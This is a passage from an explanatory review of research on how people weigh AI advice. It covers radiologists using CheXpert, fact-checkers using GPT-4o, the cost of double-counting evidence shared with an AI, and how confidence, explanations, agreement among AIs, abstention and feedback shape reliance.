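If d is 1, automation neglect alone never makes a person cross her decision threshold when an ideal updater would not. Suppose her own log-odds are −1, the AI's evidence is +2, and her threshold is 50%, which is 0 in log-odds. An ideal updater would reach +1 and change her decision. A person with b between 0 and 1 ends up between −1 and +1, so she may stop short of the threshold and miss the benefit of the AI's advice.

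Automation bias can do harm because people give the AI's evidence too much weight. With b = 2 and AI evidence of +0.7, the same person moves from −1 to +0.4 and abandons a decision she should have kept, since an ideal updater would move only to −0.3.

A d other than 1 can also do harm, because the AI's presence alone changes how much she believes her own evidence. In the radiology experiment, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease, which puts the threshold for follow-up at a 33% chance of disease. With a d of 0.88, a radiologist who put the chance at 32% would move to 34% after an AI result that contained no information, and would recommend follow-up. This changes the decision only for radiologists who start between about 31 and 33%, so it matters little here.

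Ignoring the evidence that a person and an AI share is a more serious error. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the doctor and the AI both flagged a patient because of the same blurred patch, the AI's flag may add nothing. A doctor who treated the two flags as independent would then estimate the probability at 83% when it was still 6.5%.

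This error can even make people change their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 15% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray puts the chance of disease at 60%. An AI that has analysed the same shadow puts it at 30%. Because 30% is above the 15% base rate, a radiologist who thought the AI's estimate was independent would become more confident that the patient has the disease. But the AI gave only 30% with the same shadow to go on, which is probably a reason to become less confident. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive values of b and d, neglecting shared evidence can make advice harmful in some cases.

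### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. In some conditions they also saw probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and in some they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

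The researchers used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids.

| Radiologists | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | Read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions | Nobody reads the same patient with and without the AI |
| 33 | Read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a patient | They may remember earlier readings |
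| 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | The AI's effect mixes with that of a second look |

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the probability they gave it averaged above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

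The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when measured against the panel's verdicts. When the researchers used the participating radiologists' average assessments as the standard instead, the AI fell to between the 43rd and 48th percentile.

When radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own were about 18% closer to them. But their average distance from the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.226 without help and 0.003 higher with the AI, a difference well within the margin of error. Seeing the clinical history reduced the distance by 4%.

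Average accuracy barely changed because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave roughly 20 to 60%. That loss is hard to reconcile with ideal updating, which should not lower average accuracy in any range of AI output. Radiologists also became more accurate when they had been unsure without the AI, and less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Part of this second loss could be ordinary inconsistency, because a radiologist who gives a finding a 2% probability in a healthy patient on one reading will often give a higher number on another, with or without an AI. The comparison by AI output doesn't have this problem.

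### Estimating the weights

To estimate b and d, the researchers needed to know what an ideal updater would have believed. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's output and each radiologist's unaided probabilities, using data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They also used other radiologists' reports to correct for noise in the unaided probabilities. This method assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading of the X-ray shares with the AI's. The researchers then compared three accounts of how radiologists update.

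| How radiologists treat the AI's evidence | b | d | Misfit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent of their own | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| Allowing for overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.2 |
| Allowing for overlap across all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.3 |

In every version, radiologists give the AI's judgement far less weight than their own. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the estimate of b doubles between the second version and the third. The first version fits best, and only it reproduces the harm from middling AI predictions. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average made the same mistake as in the example of the shadow, raising their probabilities when an ideal updater would have lowered them.

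Agarwal and colleagues checked this by sorting cases by the predicted effect of neglecting shared evidence. In the quarter of cases where radiologists who neglect it should still do better with the AI, average error fell by 0.095. In the 23% where neglect should move them in the wrong direction, error rose by 0.042. In the remaining cases, where it should move them in the right direction but possibly too far, error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common the cases are, these changes sum to close to zero, consistent with the lack of change in average error overall.

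The best-fitting model greatly underestimates the gain, though. It predicts a fall of 0.018, but the actual fall was 0.095, so it must leave out something about when radiologists use the AI well. One possibility is activation, since a b of 0.26 could be an average over many cases in which a radiologist ignored the AI and some in which she gave it nearly full weight.

The researchers also considered whether radiologists only revise their estimates upwards, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. They rejected this because radiologists revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Another possibility is that radiologists took the AI's numbers at face value. In the first design these averaged about 31%, although the panel found the two main conditions in only 13% and 16% of cases. Radiologists who moved a little towards inflated numbers would also give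 estimates that were too high in the middle range, even if they didn't count any evidence twice.

Radiologists' mistakes in combining the AI's judgement with their own affect how a hospital should divide the work, whatever causes them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists actually behave, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

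### Overconfidence among fact-checkers

People can give an AI's judgement little weight relative to their own for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a probability from the language model GPT-4o that the researchers had calibrated. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. They would have done better to follow the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

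This under-response could mean that b is too low or that d is too high. If someone's threshold is 50%, their decision depends only on the ratio of b to d, so counting right and wrong answers can't separate the two explanations. The researchers used reported probabilities instead. In a second stage, they recruited new participants, who each judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it.

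The researchers estimated the strength of people's own evidence from the reports they made without the AI, by converting each report into how often statements given that report were true. For reports made with the AI, they matched ranks, assuming for example that a report at the 70th percentile for a given AI probability came from someone whose own evidence was also at the 70th percentile. This requires that a person's evidence fits on a single scale and that everybody updates by the same rule. It also requires that seeing the AI affects people's own evidence only through their effort, which the researchers measured by time spent and use of outside sources.

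People's final reports responded far too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the AI's. By the researchers' estimate, ideal updating would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have achieved 1.7 points of this, and correcting only the neglect of the AI just 0.1. The raw reports from the first stage suggest the same thing: of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. (The researchers also predicted accuracy directly from the AI's displayed probability, without estimating any of these weights.)

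When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted the log-odds model to their own data, they estimated b at 0.8 and d at 1.6. The next table shows both sets of estimates applied to the same evidence, under the simplifying assumptions that the two possible answers are equally common and that the AI's evidence is independent.

| Belief from own evidence | AI's evidence | Ideal updater | Radiologist (b = 0.26, d = 0.88) | Fact-checker (b = 0.8, d = 1.6) |
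|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | 65% | 33% | 35% |
| 50% | +2 | 88% | 63% | 83% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 23% | 10% |

The radiologist gives the AI too little weight and the fact-checker gives her own judgement too much, but they are almost indistinguishable in the first row. They differ clearly only when one of the two sources provides no evidence. The fact-checker uses the AI almost as well as an ideal updater when she has no evidence of her own, but she is much too confident when the AI provides none. Telling her that the AI is accurate would therefore help little, and she would gain more from learning how often her own hunches are wrong.

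### What could explain the difference

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. Neither experiment tests this, and the two experiments differ in other ways that could matter.

The two groups had different reasons to believe the AI. The fact-checkers' AI was calibrated, and they had to answer a question showing that they understood this. Radiologists read about CheXpert's performance and saw fifty examples, but its probabilities tended to be high compared with the panel's verdicts, so some of the radiologists' discounting may have been reasonable.

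The studies also define a person's own evidence differently. For the radiologists, it is the log-odds of their unaided reports, so any overconfidence in those reports is part of the starting point, and d can still be close to 1. The fact-checkers' reports were first converted to actual frequencies, so any overconfidence shows up as a d above 1. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold when they recalibrate the radiologists' reports. It also does not explain the radiologists' low b.

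The fact-checkers and radiologists also differed in how much evidence they shared with the AI. The fact-checkers' evidence was nearly independent of GPT-4o's, so they had little shared evidence to neglect. The radiologists and CheXpert used the same image, so the radiologists' b depends on how the researchers model the overlap. An experiment that gave professionals and amateurs the same task and the same calibrated AI would help to settle the matter.

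### How much overlap is too much

Ignoring shared evidence can hurt in particular cases, but a hospital or a magazine needs to know whether it hurts on average. Amin and colleagues answer this question for a person estimating a number. In their model, there are many small, independent clues about the number, and the person and the AI each average the clues they have. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had. She knows how precise each average is but treats the two as independent, so she counts the shared clues twice.

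Her expected squared error with the AI's help is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A.

Each τ is a precision, the inverse of a variance. τ_0 measures what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H the person's clues and τ_A the AI's. The first term is the error she would have if no clues were shared, and the second is the cost of overlap. Without the AI, her error is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H). Comparing the two shows that if less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to her, the AI always helps. If more than half are, it helps only when

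τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H),

so a weak AI makes her worse.

For example, let τ_0 and τ_H both be 1 and let the overlap λ be 0.6. The person's error alone is 0.5. A weak AI with a precision of 0.2 raises it slightly, to 0.504. An AI as precise as she is lowers it to 0.467, which is better than either could do alone. An AI with a precision of 1.6 lowers her error to 0.426, but the AI's error alone is 0.385, so she would do better to leave the estimate to it. If the overlap is above 0.75, with these values of τ_0 and τ_H, the two together never do better than the better of them alone, however precise the AI is.

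Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between a person's information and an AI's stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, as long as the systems keep drawing on the same kinds of data. If people also keep double-counting the shared information, a good enough AI will eventually do better alone than the two combined. This would never happen with an ideal updater, because any clue that only she had would still improve the estimate.

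The person in this model gives the AI's evidence full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it a weight of 0.26. If the weight is b, a weak AI starts to do harm at an overlap of 1 − b/2 instead of 1/2, which is 0.87 for the radiologists. In the example with the weak AI, their discounting would turn a small loss into a small gain, with an error of 0.493 instead of 0.504. These numbers don't carry over directly to yes-or-no diagnoses, but they suggest that distrust of the AI partly protects people from double-counting. Training radiologists to trust an AI more could then backfire, unless they also learn to recognise which of its evidence they have already seen.

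## What changes reliance from one case, task or person to another

Radiologists gave an AI's evidence far less weight than fact-checkers did, but the two groups had different tasks, AI systems and knowledge. Each of these differences could affect how often people accept advice by changing their confidence in their own answers, their discrimination or their decision threshold.

A lower threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, whereas better discrimination can raise the hit rate alone. Both rates also rise when people are less confident in their own answers, so researchers need to know how confident people were before they saw the advice.

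### Confidence, difficulty and time

People accept advice less often when they feel sure of their own answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their study, 27 master's students chose the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the 206 cases where a student and the AI disagreed, students switched 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% at the highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), after adjustment for whether the student and the AI were right.

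This is the right direction if confidence tracks accuracy, because the AI is less likely to be right when Ana's own answer is more likely to be right. But the analysis does not report how often students were right at each level of confidence, so we can't tell whether their confidence made them too stubborn. It may have, since their confidence before the advice averaged 3.66 out of 5 and only 37% of their first answers were right. The estimate also mixes differences between cases with differences between people. A student may switch less on the puzzles she feels sure about, and a student who feels sure about everything may rarely switch at all.

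Researchers have to measure confidence before the advice appears, because advice changes it. When Cohen and colleagues added an explanation to the AI's answer, the students' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 but their accuracy did not improve. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive an AI's advice ended up more confident in the AI's information than people who did the task without advice.

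Reliance also depends on difficulty, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link more challenging tasks to stronger over-reliance. This can happen even when people are no less careful and choose the best criterion for each kind of case. Suppose Ana's d′ stays at 0.67 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. On claims where she and the AI are equally likely to be right when they disagree, her best criterion is 0, and she accepts 37% of the AI's wrong answers. On harder claims, where the AI is right in three disagreements out of four, her best criterion is −1.64, and she accepts 90% of its wrong answers.

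When a person finds a case difficult, that is a good reason to defer to the AI only if the AI tends to make mistakes on different cases. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) describes an experiment with distorted photographs in which the AI was also often wrong about the images that left people unsure.

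Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which the direction depended on the task and on when the pressure began. Someone who has to hurry before giving her first answer has weaker evidence of her own, which is a good reason to accept advice. If the pressure begins after she sees the advice, she has less time to check it, so she should be worse at telling good advice from bad, and she may keep her first answer.

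### Explanations and stated certainty

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people judge advice better when they can see more of how an AI reached it. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had given an overall verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of these verdicts were right. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations. Everyone saw the advice together with the car and answered once.

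| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The last two columns give d′ and c, calculated from the rates that Mishra and colleagues report. Participants didn't give a first answer, so the rates measure agreement with the AI, and d′ also reflects what participants knew about cars. The differences in d′ are within sampling error, but c is clearly lower in the last row than in the first. Participants who saw everything agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because the AI was usually right, though always following it would have given 75%.

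Explanations had a larger effect in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students answered ten questions from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the right answer. Students who also saw its explanations agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answers. A lower threshold could not explain both increases, because it would have led students to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes.

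The explanations may have helped because they contained information about the questions. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to describe how each of the four options related to the argument, so a student could have found the right answer in the explanation even when the AI chose another. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations in their study showed people how the AI reached its verdict but gave them no new evidence about the car.

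On visual puzzles, by contrast, Cohen and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations. A hundred students, in five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The experiments on puzzles and legal questions also used different AI models and kinds of explanation, so they can't show which difference mattered.

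Stated certainty can improve discrimination only if it is lower when the AI is wrong. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities over several options. On the legal questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities for wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, slightly less often than students who saw the answer alone.

### Several AIs that agree

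Three advisers who agree are usually more convincing than one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made one kind of prediction about 50 profiles: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered before and after seeing the advice. Each AI was right on 70% of the profiles. The table shows how often people with three AIs switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

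| Task | Panel | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split | 37% | 35% |

Both rates were higher in every task when the AIs were unanimous. Some of the increase was reasonable, because three AIs that are each right 70% of the time would be right 93% of the time when unanimous if their mistakes were independent. But these AIs had learned from the same data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that. The profiles may also have contributed, since a panel is more likely to agree on some profiles than on others, and people may have been more easily persuaded to change their answers on those same profiles.

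Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing who could see the separate verdicts and by making the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts agreed, people who could see them followed 80% of correct advice and 75% of wrong advice, compared with 71% and 62.5% for people who could not. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. So participants treated agreement as evidence that the advice was correct, although in this study it was not. Agreement might be some evidence in ordinary use, but both verdicts came from the same model, and someone who counts them as independent makes the same mistake as the radiologists who neglected shared evidence.

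A second opinion can also make people less willing to follow AI advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions from other people or another AI generally reduced over-reliance on the first AI but increased under-reliance. A higher threshold for accepting advice would produce both effects. However, a second AI that usually agreed with the first did not clearly reduce over-reliance.

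### Expressing doubt and withholding advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that first-person doubt from a language model ("I'm not sure") can reduce over-reliance when people look up information. This could also be because people became more sceptical of every answer. Warmth seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38 to 44% of participants withdrew their approval of an expert position after talking to an AI, whether or not the AI was warm or tailored its arguments to them.

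An AI can also withhold advice. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, each with two good options and several bad ones. The AI advised one group on every decision and withheld its advice from the other group on two decisions chosen at random. On the last two decisions, it recommended to every participant a good option that differed from their first choice.

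Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted the AI's final advice if it had always advised them, and 53.3% did if it had sometimes been silent. Among the others, acceptance was 73.4% if the AI had always advised and 68.1% if it had sometimes been silent, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that silence spares self-rated experts the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement.

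The higher acceptance after silence has two other possible explanations. The researchers had told the first group that the AI would give advice when its input was judged to be beneficial, which could have raised people's opinion of its advice. Also, when the first group received no advice, the other group received a recommendation for the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Knowledgeable participants might have concluded that the AI was contradicting correct answers, in which case the difference would partly reflect the AI's lost credibility in that group. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment cannot show any effect on people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

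### The task and who pays for mistakes

Reliance varied considerably by subject in Tsuchiya and Baba's three tasks. People advised by a single AI switched to its answer in 54% of disagreements about income, 43% about dating and 33% about reoffending, although the AI was equally accurate on all three. Discrimination between correct and incorrect advice was poor on every task, so the tasks differed mainly in how willing people were to switch.

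Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the reluctance to follow AI advice on reoffending to the high stakes, which they had reminded participants about. But in the acceptance rule, making both kinds of mistake twice as bad leaves the threshold unchanged, so high stakes alone make no difference. They raise the threshold only if people would feel worse about a mistake they made by following a machine than about the same mistake made alone. One participant's comment, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility", fits this explanation.

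The questionnaires give this explanation some support. People with five AIs were less confident at first about reoffending (3.59 out of 6) than about income (3.90), yet they switched in 40% of disagreements about reoffending and 60% of those about income, so greater confidence does not account for the reluctance. A lower opinion of the AI does not seem to account for it either, since they rated the AI's intelligence relative to their own at 3.44 for reoffending and 3.61 for income. For dating the rating was only 2.78, so a low opinion of the AI could explain the reluctance in that task. These are small groups of different people, and the experiment did not vary who would suffer from a mistake, so the explanation remains a guess.

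Personal and moral dilemmas may have no right answer, and then hit rates, false alarm rates and d′ are undefined. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which advisers people want for such dilemmas. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed each person three chatbots' advice on eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. One chatbot recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

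When participants chose whom to ask, they picked the third chatbot most often, in 40% of cases. Someone who consults an adviser like this and then ignores its recommendation may still have found the advice useful, so a low rate of switching is less informative here than for factual questions. Participants also became warier as the AI's role grew. They rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about whom to consult on a new task, but in 38% of choices about which could act for them. Users have no chance to catch the mistakes of an AI that acts alone, which makes a bad recommendation more harmful and should raise the threshold. But these choices between advisers were hypothetical, so participants did not experience the results.

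### Differences between people

When the AI always advised, self-rated experts in the finance experiment accepted its final advice about half as often as other participants. Stubbornness is only one possible explanation, because someone who has already picked one good option gains nothing by switching to the other. Adjusting for the quality of the first answer, confidence, response times and other factors reduced the gap in the odds of acceptance from about 4.5-fold to threefold. The remaining gap could mean that the experts had a higher threshold for accepting advice or a lower opinion of the AI.

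Personality seems to matter less. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to sort statements about food, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two, into facts and myths. For each of ten statements, participants could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict. Four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants also completed a questionnaire on decision style, including "buckpassing", a tendency to leave decisions to others. People who scored high on buckpassing looked at 33% of the verdicts, compared with 25% for people who scored low.

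That difference is real but small. The three styles that Mei and colleagues measured explained 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked. A model that also allowed for all other differences between people and between statements explained 47%. People's opinion of their own knowledge predicted whether they looked better than their style did. The odds of looking were about 1.8 times as high for people who called their knowledge of nutrition average as for those who called it above average.

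People choose whether to look at advice before they can accept it, and that choice makes the advice's effect harder to estimate. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who had looked at its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had not. This difference overstates the harm if people mostly looked when they were unsure, because they would have made more mistakes in those cases anyway.

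Evidence on other traits is weak or ambiguous. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) asked 549 British professionals to allocate a budget before and after AI input. Neither mindfulness nor belief in one's own creativity alone predicted who would revise their allocation, but the two together were modestly associated with revision. *Personalized to Persuade* links greater AI literacy to more reliance, and Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research suggesting that people with a positive view of AI are more easily misled by it. Unless reliance on right and wrong advice is measured separately, a link between a trait and reliance could reflect either a lower threshold for accepting advice or worse discrimination between right and wrong advice.

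Still, people differ in how readily they switch. By a rough calculation from Tsuchiya and Baba's averages, each person in the single-AI income task disagreed with the AI on about 15 of the 50 profiles. If everyone had the same chance of switching, luck would give their switching rates a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation was 30.

People can differ in how often they follow the AI without differing much in accuracy. Among Mishra and colleagues' participants, the standard deviation in accuracy was 11.5 points, and with 16 cars each, luck alone would produce about 12. In their statistical model, accuracy varied a great deal between cars but hardly at all between people. If the chance of a correct decision was 64% for a car of average difficulty, it was about 41% for a car one standard deviation harder and 82% for one that much easier. Either participants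 followed the AI about equally often, or those who followed it less made up for it by knowing more about cars.

### The same person, twice

Two people may differ in how much they rely on AI in one session but not in the next, because the same person might reject an AI's answer on Monday and accept it on Friday with no new information. *(De)Noise* (2024) distinguishes this inconsistency within one decision-maker from inconsistency between decision-makers, and discusses algorithmic advice as a remedy. Such advice reduces inconsistency only to the extent that people accept it consistently.

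None of the experiments above showed the same person the same case with the same advice twice. In one, 33 radiologists read each patient's X-ray four times, but under different conditions each time. The closest evidence comes from research without AI advice. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers to a general social survey, 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire and 53% of their choices in five economic games. Decisions about advice might be more or less consistent than these.

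Suppose Ana makes the same accept-or-reject decision 80% of the time when she sees a case again. If each decision has the same small chance of departing from her usual one, that chance is about 11%, since 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. Francis Xavier and colleagues reported that 156 professionals revised their budgets after AI input. They counted any revision, including moves away from the AI's recommendation, and some of these professionals may just have had second thoughts.

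Inconsistency also makes discrimination look worse. If Ana's criterion varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of σ, then an experiment that assumes it is fixed will measure

measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 1, a true d′ of 1 appears as 0.71. Ana's hit and false alarm rates could be the same whether she judges advice well but applies a changeable standard, or judges it poorly and applies a steady one. Showing her the same disagreements again after a few weeks would reveal how much of the variation in her decisions comes from her and how much from the cases, but not whether her impressions or her standard had changed.

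### Carrying an estimate to a new setting

People used AI advice much better in the experiment with distorted photographs than in most others. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had 132 people sort images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, with help from one of three AIs. People did better with any of the AIs, including one that was less accurate than they were. They were nearly as accurate as if they had picked the right answer every time either they or the AI had it. Across Berger and colleagues' ten data sets, by contrast, people accepted only 34% of the correct advice they disagreed with.

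Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, that rating their confidence made them think, and that they learned about the AI from seeing the right answer after each image. Rating confidence can't be enough, since Cohen and colleagues' students did that too and were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. The task may also matter, because someone who sees the suggestion "bear" can look for a bear in the picture, whereas checking an answer to an abstract puzzle may mean solving it again. If so, the results with photographs show how well people use advice that they can check at a glance, and are weak evidence about a radiologist's or a car buyer's reliance.

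An average from one setting can mislead in another if the mix of people differs, even if each group behaves the same way in both. In the finance experiment, a quarter of the participants rated themselves highly enough to count as experts. Silence raised their acceptance by 15.1 points and lowered the others' by 5.3, so the average effect was almost zero. In a firm where 80% of staff rated themselves as highly, the same two effects would give an average gain of 11 points. An analyst can make this adjustment only for measured differences, and only if the effects within each group are the same in both places. They may not be, because people's willingness to switch differed greatly between the income and reoffending tasks, although the AI's accuracy and the experimental procedure did not.

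The alternative is to measure reliance where it matters, which takes a lot of data. Ana's d′ of 0.67 came from 100 claims, but only the 30 disagreements counted towards it. Its margin of error is about ±1, so her editor could not rule out that she is unable to tell the AI's correct answers from its mistakes. He would need about ten times as many claims with known answers to reduce the margin to ±0.3, and Ana would have to keep the same habits while she checked them.

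## How reliance changes with experience and feedback

Ana's habits will probably change while her editor measures them. If she finds out which answers were right, she will learn how accurate the AI is, and even if she doesn't, she will notice how often it agrees with her.

### Counting successes

When outcomes are shown, Ana can simply count. Suppose she starts out thinking that the AI is right a proportion p₀ of the time, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had already seen S of its answers checked. After c right answers and f wrong ones, her estimate should be

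(S p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

If p₀ is 80% and S is 10, one wrong answer lowers her estimate to 73% and one right answer raises it to 82%. If S is 50, a wrong answer lowers her estimate by less than two percentage points.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's estimates of an AI's reliability with this rule. Each of the 240 participants used an AI for ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten tasks that involved answering questions about images. After each task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as the rule required. But they left 67.3% of the estimates unchanged, and when they did change one, they did so by almost exactly the required amount.

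People may learn only partly from an outcome, and an unchanged report does not show an unchanged belief, as Biswas and colleagues also point out. For example, someone with a firm opinion who reports in round numbers will leave her answer at 80% after several outcomes, even if each one has changed her mind a little.

### Learning without being told

Ana often won't find out who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people then use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If Ana is 95% sure of her answer and the AI disagrees, the AI is probably wrong. If she is 55% sure, its disagreement says little about it. In their model, the estimated accuracy of an adviser, θ, is

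θ = α / (α + β), where

α = Σ [0.5 + (p − 0.5) × A]

β = Σ [0.5 − (p − 0.5) × A].

Here p is the person's confidence before the advice, and A is +1 if the adviser agrees and −1 if not. The sums run over all past encounters with that adviser. Each agreement adds p to α, and each disagreement adds 1 − p. θ is therefore the average probability that the adviser was right, judged by the person's confidence. Pescetelli and Yeung compare this rule with a cruder one that counts every agreement as a success and every disagreement as a failure.

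Suppose Ana checks five claims with an AI that gets four of them right.

| Claim | Ana's confidence | AI's answer | Who was right | Credit from outcomes | Credit from agreement | Credit weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Agrees | Both | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 60% | Disagrees | AI | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 90% | Agrees | Both | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 55% | Disagrees | AI | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
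| 5 | 80% | Disagrees | Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Estimated accuracy | | | | 80% | 40% | 58% |

The weighted rule comes closer to the truth than raw agreement because the AI mostly disagreed with Ana when she was unsure.

The rule can rank advisers, but it still underestimates how accurate good ones are. On claim 2, Ana is 60% sure and the AI disagrees. The rule gives the AI a credit of 0.40, but if she already thinks it is right 80% of the time, she should put the probability that it is right here at 73%. Pescetelli and Yeung write that weighting by confidence lets people discover that an adviser is better than they are. Their equations do not seem to allow this if people are well calibrated and make their mistakes independently of the adviser. Someone who is always 70% sure, and right 70% of the time, would give a perfect adviser an average credit of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is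 below their own accuracy of 0.70.

Ana could fix this by taking the AI's reputation into account and giving it a credit of 0.73. But then a good first impression is hard to change. If she thought the AI was right 95% of the time and it contradicted an answer she was 90% sure of, she should conclude that the AI was probably right (68%). With an S of 10, her estimate of its accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92.5%, compared with 86% if she had learned for certain that it was wrong.

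### When agreement misleads

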